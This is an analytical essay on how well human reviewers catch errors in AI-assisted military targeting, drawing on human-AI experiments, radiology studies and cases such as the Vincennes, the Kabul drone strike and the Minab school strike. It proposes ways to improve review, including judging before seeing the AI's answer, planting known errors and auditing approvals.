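Adding review teams can raise the catch rate if the teams' mistakes are unrelated. If each team catches 40 per cent of the errors that reach it, the first will miss 60 out of 100, the second will catch 24 of those, and a third will leave about 22.

But suppose that half of the 100 errors come from blurred images, which reviewers can catch by looking carefully, and half from an out-of-date database that the software and all the reviewers use. The first team stops 40 of the 50 image errors and none of the database errors, so its catch rate is still 40 per cent. A second team of equal skill stops 8 of the 10 remaining image errors, and a third stops one or two more. The 50 database errors get through however many teams there are, because each team checks the recommendations against the same database that produced them.

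Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian case with the same difficulty, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran British Post Office branches. The accounts seemed to show that money was missing, and rechecking them could only confirm it. The number of people accused was a warning from outside the accounts, since it was very unlikely that so many had turned to theft, but those in charge preferred to believe the system.

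### What happens when people and AI work together

Governments have often required human review without evidence that reviewers could do what the rules expected of them. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can therefore make faulty software seem acceptable. Green was writing mainly about civilian uses of algorithms, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) similarly argues that, in armed forces, putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

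*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in case-by-case approval.

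To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74 per cent of people working without it. But the combination did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On the measures used, relying on only the stronger of the two would have given better results on average.

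The average combines large gains and losses. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (effect size g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments illustrates this with the same interface and the same AI accuracy in two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
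| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people must have made more of the AI's correct answers wrong than wrong answers right, by about four in every hundred. In the bird task, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred answers, a catch rate of at least 63 per cent. To explain the difference, Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

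An aircraft catapult launch is one case where the machine is better. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and correcting it makes a crash more likely. The pilots watch the launch and take over afterwards.

Newer AI has not changed the general pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI, such as language models, and drew on an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI by itself.

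The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between AI that explained its output and AI that didn't, but the 2026 analysis found that people gained more when the AI explained its output. It also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. These results don't prove a cause, because experiments that used explanations may also have differed in other ways.

The 2026 figures warrant some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI model from a different developer check more, but two models can make the same mistake. The averages also mix tasks as different as writing and diagnosis, and the results varied widely. The figures are good evidence that pairing a person with a machine does not reliably combine the strengths of both, but they are not a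 basis for predicting how a targeting headquarters would perform.

### Catch rates in medical imaging

Radiology is a closer comparison, since radiologists, like imagery analysts, look at pictures that software may already have labelled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a cancer-risk category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The researchers had actually chosen the categories, and 12 were wrong.

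When the machine's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 45 per cent. They may have caught somewhat more of the wrong suggestions than this, because a radiologist could reject one wrong category and choose another.

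The experiment has some of the same weaknesses as the military ones. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong more often than a good system's would be. But unlike the surveys of civilians identifying aircraft, it tested skilled people on their own kind of work, so it gives some reason to doubt that expertise alone would make imagery analysts catch most wrong labels.

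A much larger trial shows that AI can still improve results when an organisation uses it to direct attention. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial of more than 105,000 women, software first scored the mammograms of half the women for risk. One radiologist read those scored as low risk, and two read those scored as high risk. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the other group. The AI-supported group needed 44 per cent fewer readings and had no significant rise in false alarms.

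The trial tested the whole arrangement, including the decision to have a person look at every image, and didn't measure how often radiologists corrected the software. An armed force might copy the sorting but would find it much harder to measure the results. In screening, a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a missed tumour usually becomes apparent within a few years. An armed force may never identify a burned-out truck, and an enemy who learns how the software sorts images can try to make a launcher look low-risk.

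### The *Vincennes* and the data on its screens

The evidence from real operations consists of individual cases rather than measured rates. The USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat the disaster as an example of harm from bias against automation. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found a more complicated failure.

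The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had about seven minutes from take-off to firing. Aegis's recordings later showed that the airliner was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but people in the ship's command centre reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter.

A crew member had also reported a military identification code. The inquiry thought he had probably picked up a reply from another aircraft at the airport, because his equipment was still querying that spot after the airliner had moved on. After people in the command centre heard the aircraft called an "F-14", they interpreted later readings to fit that label. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and a fixed expectation had distorted the crew's reports.

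The crew therefore rejected correct system data only in the sense that the correct height was available and they acted on a wrong one. The inquiry doesn't describe Aegis identifying the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overruling it. Aegis supplied heights, speeds and codes, which people used to identify the aircraft. They seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted its source.

How to prevent a repeat depends on whether the crew distrusted Aegis or misread it. More evidence of its reliability might have helped with distrust, but a clearer display would do more to prevent misreading. The crew had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing, and the inquiry recommended studying a display that would show this directly.

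The *Vincennes* case does not fit neatly into the error table, because the crew had no machine recommendation to approve or reject. It still suggests that human review can introduce errors, since the crew made a wrong identification from accurate data. In the 2003 Patriot losses, the machine made the wrong identification and people failed to correct it.

### Kabul

People can make such errors even with far more time, as they did in the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at the city's airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. They found one and followed it for about eight hours.

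The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. He visited a building that the watchers linked to Islamic State, and he and his colleagues loaded containers into the car. The containers almost certainly held water, but the watchers thought they held explosives. A missile hit the car in the courtyard of his home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake on 17 September. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and communication failures. He found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, but said the child was easy to miss for someone not looking for one. He found no violation of the law.

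People chose the car, interpreted the video and approved the strike, and nothing in the official account suggests that software nominated the target. The watchers did not correct their first impression in eight hours because they could make each new observation, such as a man carrying containers, fit it. If software had labelled the car as a threat that morning, the same watchers would have struggled to catch the mistake.

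The Kabul strike also shows that wrong strikes happen without AI, a baseline that discussions of machine error can omit. The useful comparison is therefore between the whole decision process with AI and the whole process without it, including the mistakes made under each. One disaster can't settle that comparison, because nobody has published how many similar decisions people got right.

### How many people died at Minab

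In Minab, unlike in Kabul, an AI system was part of the targeting process. The number of dead is disputed. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited Iranian state media's count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. The Intercept (2026) put the total at at least 175 in March 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a figure of about 180 in May.

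Other counts are lower. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The figure of at least 123 children comes from Bloomberg's investigation.

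The best current estimate seems to be a total of about 156. The prosecutor's list is the most detailed and is close to the UN's figure, although both may rely partly on the same Iranian records. It is also lower than the state media's count, so officials are less likely to have inflated it.

### What investigators have found about the strike

Within two weeks, American investigators reached the preliminary conclusion that Central Command had created the coordinates from out-of-date information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to KSL's sources. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* adds that the agency's "target coding" already labelled the school building as a military target when the coding reached Central Command. The building was therefore mislabelled before the final reviews.

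The targeting information on the school had been wrong for years. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that walls and entrances separated the school from the military compound by 2017, and that an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also relays a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a clear image from about 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The images may have been too coarse, or "seven years" may be approximate. They may also have shown a building with a playground that nobody recognised as a school, in which case newer images might not have prevented the error.

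Many people then had a chance to catch the error. The New Indian Express lists intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting staff, legal advisers and commanders among the reviewers, and reports that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. This matches the shared-database example. The best independent evidence, the analyst's note from 2019, never reached the reviewers.

The military missed other opportunities to catch the error. Three sources told CNN in July that commanders had been warned repeatedly to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Central Command had also cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a team looks for signs of civilian life, which the other reviewers had no particular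 reason to do once they believed the building was military. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions and that the strike was therefore not a blameless mistake.

### Whether AI contributed at Minab

No public evidence shows that software mistook the school for a base. The database already labelled it as one. AI's reported role is less direct, and the evidence for it comes from unnamed officials who described an unreleased investigation to Bloomberg. They said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

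If this is accurate, those staff made an error of omission. Maven raised no alert about the school, and they took that to mean the record was sound. They may not have known whether the software checked for such problems. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since people can rely on a program for a check it was not built to make.

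Speed may have added to the reliance. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff took hours to prepare a proposed target list in earlier conflicts, but that Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes before the attack on Iran. The officials' account suggests that staff, with more than 1,000 targets to prepare, used the time saved to produce a longer list rather than to check old records.

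EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school as a target. The New Indian Express, summarising the same investigation, says only that the site's existing label was entered into Maven, which then helped to combine information and set priorities. If Maven ranked a site that people had already classified as a base, it would have passed on their error and perhaps made it more dangerous, but it would not have caused it.

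The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, but it does little to settle the dispute, which is about what that person relied on. By then, advisers to the defence secretary had indicated that the Pentagon would not release its report before the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

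Palantir later added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the change said the functions had already found some anomalies. This is encouraging, but the catch rate can't be calculated without knowing how many errors the functions missed. False alarms matter too, because staff who receive dozens a day may stop reading the warnings.

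### Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, revived discussion of them after Minab. According to the figures as reported by Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy falls below 30 per cent.

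The original report covered tank recognition, so the figures may not apply to other objects, and are even less likely to apply to deciding whether a building is a school. They are also at least two years old, and developers have changed Maven a good deal since. "Accuracy" could mean either the share of labels that are right or the share of real tanks that the software finds, and a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

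If 60 per cent means that six labels in ten are right, reviewers have a much harder job than in the first example. In the next table, their catch rate is still 40 per cent and their false override rate is still 5 per cent, and only the software is different.

| Share of labels that are right | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Wrong labels approved | Wrong share of all approved labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.6% |
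| 60% | 400 | 240 | 30% |
| 30% | 700 | 420 | 60% |

In practice, so many obvious mistakes would probably make reviewers more suspicious, and they would catch a larger share. Vaccaro and colleagues also give some reason for optimism. They found that combining people and software tended to help when the people were better than the software, as they were in these tests. Review may help less in bad weather, because snow or cloud that hides a tank from the software may also hide it from the analyst.

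Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator because of the danger to civilians. That check is strongest when the operator has a live view of the target.

Unnamed Israeli officers in Yuval Abraham's April 2024 article said that, early in the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found that the software was wrong about the person's links to Hamas in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputes both this error rate and the officers' account of the system.

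Even if the officers are right, a sample of 300 names would leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The checkers also compared each name with other intelligence, some of which Lavender may have used, so an error in that shared intelligence could have made a wrong identification look correct. They were also checking for a link to Hamas, which is a looser test than whether the law allowed an attack on that person.

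A 10 per cent error rate across all 37,000 names that the officers mentioned would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Both this figure and the 60 per cent for Maven's labels describe output before human review, so neither measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. For Lavender, the officers' description of the review allows a rough guess at that share. If the main check was whether the target was a man, and one in ten of the people wrongly marked was a woman, reviewers could have caught at most 370 of the 3,700 errors that way, or 10 per cent.

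## Ways to make human review work better

A better procedure than the one officers described for Lavender would help reviewers notice more kinds of mistake and show commanders how often reviewers catch mistakes. Most improvements take up reviewing time, so they must stop enough bad recommendations to justify the delay.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

In a judgment-first procedure, an analyst looks at the picture of the truck and writes down what it shows before the software's label appears. The analyst can change the answer afterwards, but only deliberately, and the system records the change.

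Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with help from an AI system. Eleven saw its results at once, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. The system flagged a finding when its confidence reached 0.6, much as Maven draws a box around a truck that scores high enough.

Radiologists who saw the results at once reported 48 per cent of findings just above 0.6 and only 20 per cent of those just below, although both should look about equally convincing in the X-ray. For radiologists who diagnosed first, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent. The flag still seems to have influenced them, but about half as much.

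Each answer was yes or no, so the results also give a catch rate and a false override rate. These are the figures for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree:

| | AI results shown at once | Diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 62% | 66% |
| False override rate | 4% | 6% |

With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, and 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, judging first would stop two more wrong recommendations but also reject 19 more correct ones. That trade-off could be worthwhile for strikes on fixed buildings, because staff can look at a rejected target again.

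The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate overall than they were. The procedure did not measurably slow diagnosis, which took 191 seconds per image with it and 189 without, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real delay.

Other civilian studies support having people judge before they see the AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large experiment by Green and Chen in which this order improved the joint performance of people and AI. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants in criminal cases. Wrong advice did more damage when people saw it before making their own judgment. All the West Point cadets answered before seeing any advice, so their results can't show whether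 the order mattered.

### Making the reviewer stop and think

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways to keep people from quickly agreeing with an AI. They analysed answers from 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its suggestion at once, while others had to give their own answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

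When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people responded as follows:

| | Followed the AI | Chose correctly | Made a different mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Answer first, click or wait | 48% | 27% | 26% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% | 51% |

The interruptions raised the catch rate from 36 to 52 per cent, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong. Across all the questions, the interruptions made no difference to accuracy, which implies that people did worse with them when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, people chose correctly on those questions about 67 per cent of the time with an interruption and 72 per cent without one. The three designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple pause.

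People who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A headquarters that chooses an interface by asking users which they prefer could therefore choose badly.

Organisations can also require reviewers to give reasons for their decisions. Many would ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrules the machine. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) warn in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that such a rule makes it harder to disagree and turns the machine's answer into the default. Requiring a reason for approvals too would remove this imbalance. The reason should cite evidence that a second reviewer can check, such as "launch rails visible in yesterday's drone video", rather than repeat the system's answer, as "matches system label" does.

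Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two tools that go further. A reflection machine gives the reviewer questions to consider, such as what else the truck could be or what is missing from the file. A defeater presents a reason to doubt the recommendation. The reason may be a problem with the data, such as the only image of a building being seven years old, or evidence against the conclusion, such as a website for a school at the same address.

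The evidence for these tools is thin. Jovchevski and colleagues make a philosophical case and report no new experiment. They accept that reflection machines don't suit decisions made in seconds, and that too many defeaters could overload people. They also distinguish reviewers who never look at contrary evidence from those who see it and follow the machine anyway. Displaying the evidence should help the first group more than the second. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions barely changed how well people's reliance on the AI matched its accuracy, and people still tended to follow it when it was wrong.

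Intelligence agencies teach a similar method, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested it on working analysts. Those who had learned and used the method were slightly less accurate than colleagues who had not. Statistically combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially. A procedure that makes people consider alternatives may therefore not improve their answers, even if it seems rigorous.

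### Showing sources and uncertainty

In one experiment, showing Israeli soldiers the source data closed the gap between their approval of human and machine recommendations, but the experiment doesn't show whether they caught more errors. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations failed to stop people accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. An old photograph of a barracks, for example, may make a wrong label more convincing.

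Showing the system's uncertainty seems more useful, provided that the numbers are reliable. In *Engaging with AI*, people who saw the system's confidence followed its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A confidence score would have helped little at Minab, where the database was wrong and the software could have given a false record a high score. Showing the date and origin of each item alongside the score would help with that kind of error.

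*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that showing an AI's intermediate steps could help people on hard tasks when the AI's advice was misleading. But people who made mistakes at those steps sometimes then rejected good advice, and the extra mental effort of reading the steps may have cancelled some of the benefit.

*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes US Navy displays designed to help officers in a ship's command centre weigh competing explanations of what they see. Baseline tests showed that existing systems served experienced Navy officers poorly. This is good evidence that the officers needed better displays, but it doesn't show that the new ones met that need.

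### Planting known errors

Airports can measure how often screeners miss threats by using threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the machine shows whether it was a planted picture. If it was, the picture is removed and the screener examines the bag again. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears when a screener misses a planted item. Airports typically add these pictures to the images of 1 to 4 per cent of bags. The pictures also keep screeners in practice, since people more often miss things they rarely see.

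Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also tended to find more real items. But screeners caught 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images, so results from planted images overstate how well screeners detect real items.

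One reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate such images. About a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could improve their scores without getting better at finding guns.

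A targeting headquarters could test its reviewers by planting false nominations. Staff might take a building they know to be a clinic, label it a headquarters and write a file like the others in the queue. They would also need to plant nominations they know to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them.

Suppose that reviewers stop 40 of 50 planted errors. The estimated catch rate, p, is 0.8. With n cases, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057. The usual 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 69 to 91 per cent. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 67 to 89 per cent.

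| Planted errors stopped, out of 50 | Estimated catch rate | 95% range (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |

A test of 50 cases can distinguish poor review from good, but a team that misses one error in 14 could still get a perfect score. Halving the range of plausible miss rates takes about four times as many cases.

If a headquarters reviews 1,000 nominations a day and 2 per cent of them are planted errors, it will review 50 planted errors in two and a half days. Reviewing these at 6 minutes each takes five hours of staff time. Fifty is enough to assess a team of ten as a whole, but not its individual members, who will have seen about five each. Buser and colleagues found that roughly comparing screeners required about 100 planted images per person. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a higher standard,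 which required 214 on average.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If the same team stopped 40 real errors and its catch rate is 80 per cent, there were probably about 50 in total, of which about 10 got through. With the Wilson range for the catch rate, that estimate runs from 5 to 20. These estimates hold only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Staff who trust an old database won't think to plant the errors it contains, so some test files should use outdated records, such as one that still lists a building as a barracks after it has been converted.

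### Keeping planted cases away from weapons

Airports can test screeners by adding a fake gun to an X-ray image and then deleting it, but a false target nomination planted to test reviewers could lead to a real strike. The safest method is to replay old nominations on a copy of the system that has no connection to weapons or live orders. However, reviewers may behave differently if they know nothing is at stake.

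Planting cases in a live queue would require several independent barriers. Each planted file could contain pictures and text but no coordinates that a weapon could use. The software could remove the case as soon as the reviewer decides and block it from reaching a commander. In case the software fails, a separate team could keep its own list of planted cases and check every outgoing strike order against it. The team would also have to delete each planted file from every database afterwards, or another analyst might cite it as intelligence. If these barriers can't be tested thoroughly, the headquarters should use only the replay.

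Removing test cases early means they test reviewers but not lawyers or commanders. A full exercise could test those groups. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted item. An analyst who questions a nomination and learns it isn't a test could make the same mistake.

### Workload and a second opinion

A headquarters could set a minimum review time for each item, perhaps by disabling the approval button for two minutes. The closest test is the 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Even a 30-second wait on each of 1,000 nominations would take more than eight hours of staff time, and a reviewer can spend the wait doing nothing.

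Limiting the number of nominations is probably better, because it gives reviewers time by reducing their work. The headquarters with ten reviewers, for example, would accept no more than 1,000 nominations a day unless it added staff. Some valid targets would then have to wait. Long shifts can also affect review. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high.

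A second reviewer helps most when they have different data and haven't seen the first reviewer's answer. Two people at the same screen may provide little more protection than one. In a 1992 flight-simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 75 per cent of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the wrong engine, but only 25 per cent made that mistake with a traditional checklist. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, writes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that crews using the automated checklist also talked less before deciding.

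Independent review at least doubles the staff time and also increases false overrides. If each of two reviewers independently rejects 5 per cent of correct nominations, and either can stop a strike, together they will reject almost 10 per cent. The extra staff time and false overrides may be acceptable for a strike near a hospital but not for every nomination.

### Refusal, training and audits

Reviewers also need to be able to refuse approval without damaging their careers. Hay points out that a commander who follows AI advice and is wrong can claim to have used the best tool available, whereas one who trusted their own judgment may look negligent. A headquarters could reduce this pressure by judging decisions to follow or reject AI advice on the evidence available at the time, and by not ranking reviewers by how many targets they approve. None of the experiments covered here tested such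 protection. The closest evidence is Skitka and her colleagues' finding that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. This supports holding reviewers accountable for making good decisions, but not for agreeing with the machine or meeting a quota.

Training should cover situations where the system is known to fail, such as when trucks are under trees or records are out of date. CSET recommends qualifying exams for people involved in lethal operations, regular certification of their units, and an officer in each unit who records software flaws and user mistakes. These proposals are sensible, but CSET's summary includes no measurements of their effect on how often reviewers catch errors. The cadets did better than civilians, but this may not have been because of their training.

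Audits should include approved nominations as well as rejected ones. In the earlier example, reviewers approved 915 recommendations, 60 of them wrong. A random sample of 100 approvals would include six or seven of those errors on average, while a sample of rejections would include none. Auditors would need newer images or other independent data, and enough time to use them. Auditing before the strikes would delay some of them but could prevent those based on errors the audit finds.

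### Does friction become a habit?

Critics can fairly object that extra steps waste time and that people soon learn to click through them. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that routine could turn reflection into another form of rubber-stamping. They suggest varying the questions and adapting them to what the reviewer writes, but this design idea hasn't had a long trial. The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes on average, so it can't show whether the benefit would last through months of use.

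The objection is strongest when every item triggers the same prompt. A headquarters could instead reserve extra steps for cases where the reviewer's first answer differs from the software's, the data are old, or the expected harm is high. This would save time, but it would miss errors that the reviewer and the software both make. A random sample of apparently routine cases should therefore get the extra steps too.

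A headquarters can plant errors to test whether a prompt still works. Suppose reviewers stop 68 per cent of planted errors without the prompt and 80 per cent with it. With 50 cases in each group, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is about 17 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 in each group, the margin falls to about 9 points. If a test of that size shows no benefit, the headquarters should consider dropping the prompt and using the time elsewhere.

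### Tests on military staff

Most of the direct evidence comes from civilians.

| Measure | Tests on civilians | Tests on military or intelligence staff |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Radiologists, online workers and others | Cadets judged first, but with no comparison group |
| Pauses and reflective questions | Online workers and other volunteers | None among these studies |
| Comparing explanations | None among these studies | No gain in accuracy for intelligence analysts |
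| Showing source data | Mixed results | Changed Israeli soldiers' approvals, with no known catch rate |
| Planted errors | Airport screeners, on a large scale | None among these studies |
| Limits on workload | Airport screeners' performance over time | None among these studies |

Hay argues that the Army can't assume civilian results will hold for exhausted soldiers in danger. He proposes experiments at its combat training centres that vary stress, fatigue and pace, and compare different ways of displaying AI advice. Planted errors would suit these experiments because they wouldn't have to involve real weapons. A unit could review one set of nominations when rested and a similar set after two nights of little sleep. The difference in the share of planted errors it caught would help commanders decide how long a shift should last.

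## Nuclear warning and decisions to go to war

A targeting headquarters can test its reviewers with planted errors and give them more time if they miss too many. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack can rehearse, but they have never had a real one to learn from, and the missiles' flight time limits how long they can think. A ship's captain can let a stored rule fire interceptors because a wrong shot, however terrible, destroys one aircraft, but a wrong nuclear launch could kill millions of people and bring a real attack in return. A president's order can reach missile crews within minutes, and Lewis points out in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can countermand it if the warning proves false.

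### From a satellite to the president

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs what would happen if American satellites detected a Russian missile attack. Its timetable is an unofficial estimate by Blair, a former missile launch officer and a critic of plans for quick launch.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust |
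| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
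| 10 to 17 | The president considers the options and may consult others |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and launch land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

On this timetable the president has about seven minutes to think, while Lewis estimates two or three at best. The radars matter because they track a solid object while the satellites detect heat, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. But the radars report only after the president's briefing has begun. If they report at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to consider their findings.

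A missile from a nearby submarine would leave less time. The Pentagon once telephoned William Odom, a White House military aide, with a report of a submarine launch off Oregon, which turned out to be false. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, describes three checks on a warning. Analysts interpret the data in light of the international situation. Two kinds of sensor, using different physical principles, must agree. Officials then compare several sources in a conference. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff among those who would join the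 president's emergency conference. They can advise, but only the president can order a launch.

A government can't change the flight time of incoming warheads, but whether it needs to respond before they land is partly its choice. The pressure to do so comes mainly from missiles in silos, which can't be moved out of the way. Submarines at sea would probably survive and could retaliate later. Chambers and colleagues therefore reject the usual view that warning leads straight to launch, and they stress that a president can always wait. They still advise keeping the option of a quick launch, because an enemy has less reason to attack silos that it knows may be empty when its warheads arrive. Giving up the option would allow leaders more time to decide but lose some of that deterrent effect.

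### How often the system raises an alarm

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the report of an investigation into the American system, carried out for the Senate. Satellites compared heat sources with the known signatures of Soviet missiles, but natural events could look similar. A less sensitive system would have raised fewer false alarms but been more likely to miss a launch.

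Duty officers handled unclear signals through three levels of conference. A missile display conference examined the data. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and took steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

| Level, January 1979 to June 1980 | Number held |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
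| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 |

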